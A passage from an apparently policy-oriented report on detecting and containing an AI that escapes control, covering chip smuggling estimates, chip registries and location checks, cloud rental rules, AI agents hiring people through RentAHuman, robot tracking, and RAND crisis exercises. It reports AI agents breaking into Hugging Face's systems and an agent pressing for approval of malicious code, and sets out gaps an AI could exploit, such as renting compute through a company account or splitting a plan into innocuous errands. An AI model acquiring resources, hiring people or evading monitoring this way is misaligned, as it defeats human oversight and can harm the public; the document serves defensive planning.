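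In April 2025 TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, since the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the forbidden sales. The United States now also requires fabs to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise. A rule issued in November 2026 gives fabs fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is not on an approved list (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This approach seems sensible, because a fab no longer has to find evidence of deceit before it refuses an order.

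### Chips smuggled after sale

Once chips leave the fab, other companies build them into servers and sell them around the world. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since 2022, and a good deal of evidence suggests that many have arrived there anyway.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, published *Diversion and resale* in April 2026. The report collects allegations from court cases and news investigations. To compare different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. The allegations covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made.

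Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of that figure. Epoch attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to an alleged scheme involving employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and about 111,000 to chips that seemed to be missing from Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. No court has ruled that either allegation is true. If both proved false, the total from known cases would fall to about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

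Epoch nevertheless thinks the real total is almost certainly higher than 300,000, because some smuggling goes undiscovered. Its central estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

The width of that range comes largely from one assumption. To get from known cases to a total, Epoch divides the amount it thinks really reached China by the share of smuggling that becomes known:

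total smuggled = amount in known cases ÷ detection rate

Epoch discounts the 300,000 before using it in this calculation, to allow for false or exaggerated reports and for chips that left their owners but never reached China. Its median estimate from this method is 530,000 and its median detection rate is 25%, which imply about 130,000 for the known cases after the discounts. From that figure, total smuggling would be about 160,000 if journalists and investigators detected 80% of it, 520,000 if they detected 25%, and 1.3 million if they detected 10%.

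The same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch chose its detection range of 10 to 80% (one of its notes gives 10 to 60%) partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. The comparisons are reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The IAEA, by contrast, sets a detection target of 90 to 95% and can calculate how far its plutonium accounts fall short.

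As a check, Epoch made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers reselling smuggled chips in the Chinese market by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. The low ends of these ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends give 1.8 million, so this method is no more precise than the first. Its median for the whole period, after an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

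The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on news reports, and some of the same chips may appear in each. Other estimates are not fully independent either. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of its model. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure and arrived at a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

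Public records show much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips over about six months, and it identified 50 suspect shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade. Court cases support this view, since prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme alone involved $2.5 billion worth of servers.

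Even a high detection rate for chip smuggling might not help contain an AI. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. Discovering a shipment two years late is as useful as discovering it early for estimating how many chips were smuggled, but it may be useless for stopping an AI from using them.

### Megaspeed's inventory

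Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, started in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000 processors.

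That leaves 50,000 processors, or 37% of the imports. Measurement error can explain material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant, but it cannot explain this gap, because processors can be counted exactly. Either the missing processors were somewhere the inspectors had not looked, or one of the totals was wrong.

Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia also told the US government that it had visited eight data centre operators. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed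 was 50,000 too low, though these may not be the same chips as the missing ones.

The claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China remains an allegation, and the company denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went there. In November 2026, Megaspeed announced an audit of its inventory, and Malaysia began investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had exported hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

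American officials suspected Megaspeed long before the public did. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that its agents, with Singaporean police, had inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. Yet Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia says its ban has stayed in force, except for parts and replacements that Commerce allowed. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed only in late November 2026.

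Nvidia had the records and expertise to count its best regional customer's chips, but it was an awkward choice because it also had sales to lose. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agents. The joint statement gives a different account, in which the Justice Department took over the criminal case after the June inspection. Whichever account is right, a government that relies on a seller's count should be able to check it.

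Serial numbers offer one way to do that. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial numbers of a server system with 72 advanced Nvidia chips in documents from a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, matched them to a shipment it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that Gigabyte did not name the customer, did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, and had required written promises against such transfers. The numbers let Gigabyte trace the system within days, but only after journalists had found it, about a year after the sale.

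### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who sat on its board and worked in business development. They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China. They also indicted other people connected with the company. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro does not face charges.

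The indictment does not specify how many servers reached China. It alleges that $510 million worth arrived between April and May 2025, and other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of all the chips reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes the true value is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The amount is uncertain by a factor of two even in the largest case, where investigators have had access to internal records.

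If the charges are true, some of the people responsible for selling the servers worked against the rules their company was supposed to apply. Smirnov had a similar opportunity at Luch, where he both handled the uranium and kept the accounts for it. Export controls rely on companies to check their own customers, which works badly if a senior salesperson wants the sale to go through. A separate compliance team would help if the salesperson could not overrule it.

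Such teams do stop some orders. In another case described by Gerut, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, most of which contained restricted chips. One company's compliance checks blocked the purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and it thinks large ones are likely to fail as a result. That may discourage some buyers, but the alleged sales suggest that plenty of others accept the risk.

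Smugglers' profits are large compared with the resources for enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, spent about $55 million a year on enforcing them when CNAS examined its budget. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made around $140 million from just three reported cases. Congress has since given BIS another $44 million, and the Trump administration wants to double the number of staff working on export controls.

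### Registries, location checks and inspections

A chip registry would identify every advanced chip and record each change of owner, from the fab to the scrapyard. Ansari compares this to the accounts kept for nuclear material and thinks governments could create one without fundamental research. CNAS proposes a simpler first step under existing American law, which is to have sellers notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership.

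With a registry, investigators could have looked up who was responsible for each of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors. They would still have had to check whether the processors were there, but they could have inspected a random sample instead of all of them. If 37% of the chips on a complete list were missing, a random sample of ten would include at least one missing chip 99% of the time. If 1% were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip. Inspectors can't use this method for plutonium in pipes and tanks.

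Visits are slow and expensive, so several proposals would have chips report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy.

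Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has security features that could support the check. Barnett and colleagues grade hardware-based location tracking as low in readiness, meaning it lacks even working prototypes, but that grade applies to new hardware that would resist tampering by its owner, whereas the cheaper version is software on existing chips. CNAS wants BIS to start with the software and require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China.

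Location checks would do much more against smugglers than against an AI that misused its own data centre, because the chips there would respond from their registered location whatever program they were running. The checks would be useful if an AI had helpers who were moving hardware somewhere else, because the chips would stop responding from that location.

Inspectors could also visit fabs to confirm that they made only approved designs or stayed within an agreed number of chips. Barnett and colleagues judge that this would take significant effort to implement, whereas they see no technological obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres. In the TSMC case, a fab inspector would have needed to know who was behind Sophgo's order as well as what was on the production line. Fab inspections therefore need to include customers' records, and probably the finished products they sell.

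More ambitious devices could measure how much computing each chip had done, which might reveal a large unauthorised project in a declared building. Ansari cites estimates that these devices would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. He warns that advanced chipmaking may not stay so concentrated for much longer than that. Forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 would consider even the shorter estimate too slow. A registry is less powerful, but governments could begin one with the chips that fabs are making now.

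### Renting computing power

Customers anywhere can use chips without possessing them, because cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour. Epoch AI leaves rented computing out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips located outside China.

The United States changed that with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau, or that have their ultimate parent in one of those places. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore,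 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, covers remote use of chips sold to China itself. It requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

These rules depend on where a customer is based, which would reveal little about an AI acting through the account of an ordinary American company. But to comply, a data centre operator must find out who its large customers are and who owns them. It would then have someone to contact if an account began to use far more computing than the customer's business seemed to need.

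Operators already collect much of what they would need to notice this. They record how many chips of each kind a customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Software can also use power and network data to recognise when a customer is training an AI model. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work.

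An AI that wanted more copies of itself would be running a finished model rather than training a new one, and many cloud customers pay to do the same. The operator would see a paying customer using AI, and the billing records would not show who had decided to rent the chips. The customer's finance department might be better placed to notice, since it would receive the bill and could ask which employee had approved it.

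Rented chips are easier to cut off than smuggled ones. Governments have little power to recover a server that has reached another country, but a cloud company can suspend an account immediately, and cloud companies routinely do so when customers break their rules. An AI that depended on rented chips would lose access to them as soon as the company identified its account and closed it.

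## Hired people and robots

An AI agent with a payment card can already hire a stranger to run an errand. No company controls the supply of labour the way TSMC controls the supply of advanced chips, because almost any adult can do this work. Robots are made in factories, and only a few companies make some of their parts, but people can do most of the same jobs. So far, though, both hired people and robots are less useful to an AI than their promoters suggest.

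### RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened the website RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, explains how it works. People list their location, skills and hourly rate. Developers connect their AI agents to the site, and the agents can then search the list, message people or post paid tasks. After the worker sends proof, usually a photograph, the site releases the payment it has been holding.

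About 590,000 people had signed up by mid-March. Tani said workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every 100 sign-ups. A Wired journalist had no success on the site, even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. He also found people micromanaging supposedly autonomous agents to promote their own start-ups. By December, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no figure for completed tasks. Listing yourself is free, so the number of profiles mostly reflects curiosity.

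Early reports also exaggerated the number of jobs. On 18 February, Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads. On 20 February, two independent researchers downloaded every public listing and found 303. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) explain the difference in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. One listing can offer hundreds of places for the same small job, and the 303 listings offered a total of 12,049 places, exactly the number of "bounties" on the homepage. The press had probably counted places rather than listings. Workers had filled only 0.8% of the places.

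*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) is the most careful survey of what people use RentAHuman for. It covers 981 listings from 31 May, with 980 on RentAHuman and one across two rival sites. Of these, 779 were real tasks, and 48.5% of those tasks required some action in the physical world.

The homepage now promotes holding signs on street corners, comparing designs, testing software and collecting data. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it, also lists recording household chores to train robots, taking photographs in shops, and an experiment with a laundromat managed by AI.

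Most of the customers are still people. According to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), Liteplo said in October that the people who run or use AI agents usually post the tasks themselves. In YeckehZaare's sample, 676 tasks were labelled as coming from a human and 72 as coming from an agent or bot, though nobody had verified the labels. The agent-labelled tasks required physical action more often (75%, against 45%), but they came from only 20 account names, so the difference may not mean much.

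There are a few signs of agents hiring people on their own initiative. Semafor mentions one that was helping to run a convention, found that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Cases like this show that an AI can already act in the physical world without a robot, by paying people. But they are very small compared with the armies of human helpers that Ord and Karnofsky describe.

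### What screening can find

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings were posted through programmatic channels, which means that software submitted them directly instead of someone filling in a form on the website. A person may have written that software and chosen every task, so an AI did not necessarily decide to offer any of these jobs. But one account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them, which a person is unlikely to have done by hand.

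The two researchers read all the listings separately, then compared their judgements. They identified six kinds of abuse: credential fraud, impersonation, automated reconnaissance, manipulation of social media, getting around authentication, and referral fraud. They then wrote seven simple screening rules, based on keywords and thresholds, and applied them to the same listings.

The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, or 17.2%. Software had posted 99 of the 303. The researchers judged 51 of the 52 flagged listings to be abusive and the other harmless. But the six categories add up to only 35 listings, and the paper does not account for the other 16 abusive ones. The abusive share of all listings could therefore be from about 12% to 17%, depending on which count is right.

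These seven rules caught every listing that the researchers considered abusive and raised one false alarm among the other 252. On paper, that is better than anything the IAEA has for plutonium. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings, so the result shows only that the rules can describe abuse they had already found. A fair test would use new listings. Still, the site appeared to have no such screening at the time, and even crude rules would have removed some blatant offers at almost no cost.

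Screening of this kind works when something is wrong with an individual task, but it is much less useful when the harm comes from several tasks combined. A supplier can learn something about the danger of a DNA order from the order alone, because it contains the product's design, whereas a request for an errand describes only the errand and not the plan it belongs to. If ten tasks are each lawful and ordinary, a filter that examines them one at a time will pass all ten, and each decision will be correct given the text of that request.

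A platform could look for combinations of tasks instead, but the 303 listings make 45,753 possible pairs and about 4.6 million groups of three. Grouping tasks by customer would narrow the search, though the result would still be hard to interpret. Someone opening a shop also needs deliveries, photographs, measurements and a person to wait for the electrician, and has no reason to explain the whole plan to each worker. A platform also sees only its own listings.

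The company that runs the agent is in a better position, because its records may show all the tasks together, along with the instruction that led to them. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the company require a person's explicit approval before an agent can hire anyone for high-risk kinds of work. As in an automated laboratory, the company would have to keep this check outside the agent's control.

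### Payment and identity checks

Payment is the nearest thing to a chokepoint in hired labour, because few strangers will work for nothing. RentAHuman accepts cryptocurrency but also uses the payment company Stripe, as does CarbonSkills, a smaller, similar site. All but 13 of the 303 listings in the February study quoted their price in dollars or euros. A card payment leaves a record with the platform, the payment company and the bank, and any of them can stop the payment.

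Existing identity checks mostly apply to workers, though knowing who is hiring would be more useful for monitoring an AI. Workers on CarbonSkills must pass Stripe's identity check before they can receive their money, while customers pay by card. RentAHuman sells verified accounts by subscription, at $9.99 a month when Becher described the site. These checks protect customers from fraudulent workers and help payment companies follow financial rules.

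Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can hire people through ordinary labour platforms only once a user has given it card details or a login. The bank will therefore usually have identified the account holder, which would give investigators a name to start from. But if the agent spent its employer's money on something the employer had not asked for, the bank would see a small payment from a known customer. The median price in the February study was $25 per worker, so a hundred workers would cost $2,500, which a medium-sized company might spend on taxis in a month.

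The company that holds the account can do more than the bank. It can give its agent a card with a low limit, require approval for each new payee and have someone compare the bill with the work the agent was assigned. These controls need no new technology or law, but they depend on the company caring about sums that are small by its standards.

Platforms can also refuse people outright. In *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a July 2026 commentary in JURIST, an Iranian lawyer describes trying to register with RentAHuman and learning that its tasks were not available in Iran. The site cited no particular law. The lawyer argues that automated filters of this kind tend to block far more than sanctions require. So a platform can easily exclude an entire country, but such a block is a poor guide to whether any given task is dangerous.

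### Who is responsible

A monitoring scheme works better if somebody gets into trouble for not looking. With hired labour it is often unclear who that would be.

Established platforms limit their responsibility for the work arranged through them. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* state that the company is not an employer, that it does not supervise, direct or monitor its workers, and that the client is responsible for deciding the task. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *participation agreement*, which covers small online jobs, classifies workers as independent contractors. These terms make sense for a business that introduces strangers, but they also mean that the company with the best view of the listings takes no responsibility for monitoring the work.

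When an AI agent hires a worker, it is unclear who the worker's contract is with. An agent is not a legal person, so the other party has to be the developer, the account owner or the platform, and JURIST's commentary notes that the law has not settled which. The law also has not settled whether the worker is an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their work, but in January 2026 a court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. Software tends to specify tasks very exactly, which strengthens the argument for employee status. A ruling that the worker is an employee would help monitoring indirectly, because there would have to be an employer whom the authorities can name.

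Criminal law has a larger gap. Under English law, a person who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime is an "innocent agent" and is not guilty. The law treats the person who arranged the act as if they had committed it. According to Krook, nobody may be liable if an AI arranged the act without its user's knowledge. The AI cannot be guilty because it is not a legal person, the user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one.

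Krook would close part of the gap with strict liability, or responsibility without proof of intent. It would apply to users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and to developers for some public harms. This seems right for users, because it would give an agent's owner a reason to read its bills. For workers it could backfire. A monitoring system that relies on people coming forward should not punish them for doing so, but a worker who realised halfway through a job that it was part of something bad would be admitting to an offence by reporting it.

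### Whether people would notice and report

A weaker form of Timothy Lee's argument that people would not put up with working for a hostile AI applies here. Hired workers can see what they are doing and judge whether it is wrong. They can turn a job down, ask what it is for or call the police, and an AI that hired hundreds of them would take that risk with each one.

There is some evidence that people will refuse to help with harmful acts or will report them. In the AISI test of July 2026, an agent pressed for approval of malicious code, and a human reviewer refused. Insiders and exiles helped to expose the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran. Amazon Mechanical Turk has a page where users can report violations, although that doesn't show how many people use it.

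The evidence from labour markets is less encouraging. Some of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as abusive attracted dozens of applicants, though some might have backed out once they learned more about the work. But Mehta and Deshkumar also cite earlier research on Freelancer.com, a general site for online work, which found some form of abuse in about 30% of the jobs. Evidently plenty of people took such jobs, or customers would have stopped offering them.

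People will also do things without knowing why. iProfesional reports that somebody in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing did not say what this was for, but the task was harmless and most people would see no reason to ask. Workers could not reliably tell whether a person or software had posted a listing, because 300 of the 303 listings in the February study were labeled "human", including all 99 that software had posted. The platform knows which channel each listing came through, so it could already show this to workers.

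How much protection people provide depends mainly on how much they know. Suppose that a worker with grounds for suspicion reports a job 2% of the time. If 100 workers have such grounds, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If none of them has seen anything odd, hiring 100 people adds almost nothing to the chance of a report. People hired for short errands learn little about what they are helping with, whereas running a laboratory, a data centre or a factory takes skilled staff who come back every day, talk to each other and see what arrives on the lorries. The argument that people would notice is therefore much stronger for the big industrial projects an AI might need than for a handful of errands, though staff at a lawful company may have nothing to report until very late.

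### What robots can do

Robots can't become suspicious, so an AI with enough of them would not face this risk. But robots have practical limits. Mercedes-Benz has been trialling humanoid robots in its factories, where the work is fairly predictable. Even there, a robot that handled 95% of parts correctly would need somebody to fix its mistakes on the other 5%.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too, though they weren't designed mainly for this. That matters for monitoring because the system that makes a plan could also operate the robot that carries it out, without special software that a supplier might control. But errors build up over a long job. If a robot succeeded at 60% of its tasks, a job that required five in a row without retries would succeed only about 8% of the time.

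Robots are also scarce compared with people. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat one job. Omdia, a market research firm, put shipments of humanoids in 2025 at about 13,000. RentAHuman alone lists about 60 times that many people. For the next few years, an AI that needed work done outside a factory would usually find it cheaper and more reliable to hire a person than to use a robot.

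### Whether governments could track robots

Some robot parts come from very few places. The strongest small motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes more than 90% of these magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. Robot joints also need precision gears, and the Japanese company Nabtesco says it supplies about 60% of those used in medium and large industrial robots.

China has already used magnets as a checkpoint by requiring export licences for some of them since April 2025. Elon Musk said that month that the Chinese authorities wanted assurances that the magnets in Tesla's humanoid robot would not have a military use. This check on the buyer's purpose is much like those for chips and DNA. Such checks would reveal little about robots in general, because the same kinds of magnet go into electric cars, wind turbines and loudspeakers. Gears are more specific to robots, but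 Chinese manufacturers now compete with the Japanese ones, and a gear maker usually sells to a robot factory without knowing who will buy the robot.

Tracking finished robots would be more informative, and there would not be too many to track, since governments already register tens of millions of new cars a year, each with its own identification number. The United States also requires owners to register most drones, which are flying robots, and most registered drones must broadcast their identity and position in flight. A humanoid robot has a serial number and usually a network connection, so its manufacturer could run the same kind of location check that CNAS and others propose for chips.

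Proposals for robots are less ambitious than those for chips. Lee's count of humanoids and Cotra's map of AI production could both be made from manufacturers' totals. A register of who owns each machine would go further and show whether one buyer was accumulating them. Like a chip registry, it would not show whose instructions a machine was following.

A register would also be easier to start now than later. At 2025 volumes, an order for 1,000 humanoids would be about 8% of the world's annual supply, and the manufacturer would notice it. If production reached ten million a year, the same order would be 0.01%. By then, millions of older robots would also be in circulation, many of them second-hand, and whoever started the register would have to find their owners.

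## What happens after an alarm: RAND's exercises and response studies

A gap in a chip inventory or a flagged DNA order can help contain an AI only if somebody works out what it means, decides what to do and acts in time. No government has yet had to do this for an AI that had escaped control on a large scale, so the evidence comes mostly from role-playing exercises and studies of how a response might work.

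### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a national security crisis. The 50 players included seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). One group was made up of officials only, while another had one official among its twelve players.

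Each session lasted two hours and had two rounds. In the first, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks. The players had to judge who was responsible, recommend a response and suggest how to prevent another attack. The second round was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories for unknown reasons.

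Every group spent much of the first round trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States should mobilise at once, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, the players wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

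The exercise's scenario named the culprit after a week, so it did not test whether real investigators could work that fast. A real case suggests that the AI's owner, at least, might. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach was at its height from 11 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a day after an internal alert. OpenAI already held the records of its agents' actions, but a government investigating from outside would first have had to work out whose records to ask for.

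The players in RAND's exercise also lacked the means to carry out their plans. Every group tried to shut down the machines most at risk, but the players did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off selectively. They would have needed help from the machines' makers and operators, some of them abroad. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, and noted that most of them work for private companies. They also wanted backup systems for essential services, a prearranged communication channel with China and a response plan written before the crisis. A register of robots would at least have shown them where some of the machines were and who owned them, so it might be as useful in an emergency as it is for early warning.

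These results are more useful as a list of gaps than as a forecast, because RAND chose the scenario to explore a loss of control. The exercise began after 26 deaths. An alarm from a chokepoint should come earlier, when officials might know only that a few thousand chips were missing, with nobody hurt and human smugglers the most likely explanation. They would have more time than RAND's players but far less reason to take drastic action.

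Even an unmistakable warning may not be enough. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* includes a participant's recollection of another exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The AI in that exercise went conspicuously rogue, and the players agreed to shut it down internationally. The shutdown took a few months, by which time a very capable system was beyond their reach, and they judged that they had lost. This is one person's memory of a game, so it is weak evidence about how fast events would move. But the delay was in carrying out the shutdown, and better detection would not have shortened it.

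### No agreed point at which to act

A second RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and AI companies have no common way of recognising a loss of control. They do not agree on which abilities could lead to one or which warning signs are best, and there is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. The study also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. This is a good argument for watching chokepoints, where some of those resources would change hands.

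Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want developers to set out in advance how staff will escalate a problem, and to practise doing it. They suggest that governments consider making companies report incidents, protect employees who speak out, and share more information, including by tracking computing resources.

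Of these proposals, tracking deals most directly with a physical input, and a chip registry could supply much of the information. Tracking would work better alongside the other proposals. For example, a registry that showed 3,000 chips were missing would be more useful if someone had already decided whether that was enough to alert a minister immediately.

Some preparation has begun. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. American AI companies are running their own exercises, but their planning concentrates on the political and public backlash after a disaster, and mainly on educating members of Congress, according to Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026). A bipartisan bill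 would require a kill switch on advanced AI. However, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that the strongest systems run across many computers, so disconnecting one machine would not shut them down.

### Which warning signs are physical

Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of signs that an attack may be coming. During the Cold War these included troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and drift away from safe behaviour.

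All seven are kinds of behaviour. Resource acquisition comes closest to being physical because it includes recruiting people, but its listed signals are digital, such as unexpected network connections. The list includes no physical signs comparable to troop deployments, such as missing chips, unusual DNA orders or unexplained laboratory work.

The framework also has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the indicators only in tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, and by level 5 control has broken down. These levels could be hard to apply. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed another company, which is closer to level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale, and that there may be too little time to intervene after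 detection. The upper levels are therefore more useful for describing how serious a situation has become than for giving early warning.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Ajeya Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need much the same things. Gruetzemacher's framework covers shutting this infrastructure down in an emergency, but leaves out detection and verification. Inspectors could also watch all five kinds for unexplained growth.

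### Modest measures and drastic ones

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 measures affect a single facility at most. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network. Class 2 measures are widespread emergency shutdowns, including of the electricity supply, which could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

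For accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to supervise, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against an AI working to undermine human control, he proposes a series of increasingly severe steps. Officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the danger was over. The distinction is sensible, but officials would have to know which kind of incident they faced. RAND's players had no way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and they wanted one.

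Gruetzemacher thinks a response should work even if detection and verification work poorly. That is believable for Class 0, since an operator can suspend an account on slight suspicion and apologise later if it was wrong. But it is hard to reconcile with the extremely high confidence he requires for Class 2. He also recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies to survive a shutdown, partly because leaders would then be more willing to order one.

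In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on RAND's exercise, examined three of the most extreme options: an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable. The pulse and the shutdown would severely damage society, the AI tools could themselves get out of control, and it is uncertain how well any of the three would work. He therefore emphasises prevention and planning before a crisis.

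His study covers only an AI that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so it does not show that an earlier response would fail. If anything, it suggests that responding early is more valuable, because the options left by that stage are so poor.

### The timing condition

Containment depends on a race between the people responding and the AI:

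time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < time until the AI is hard to stop

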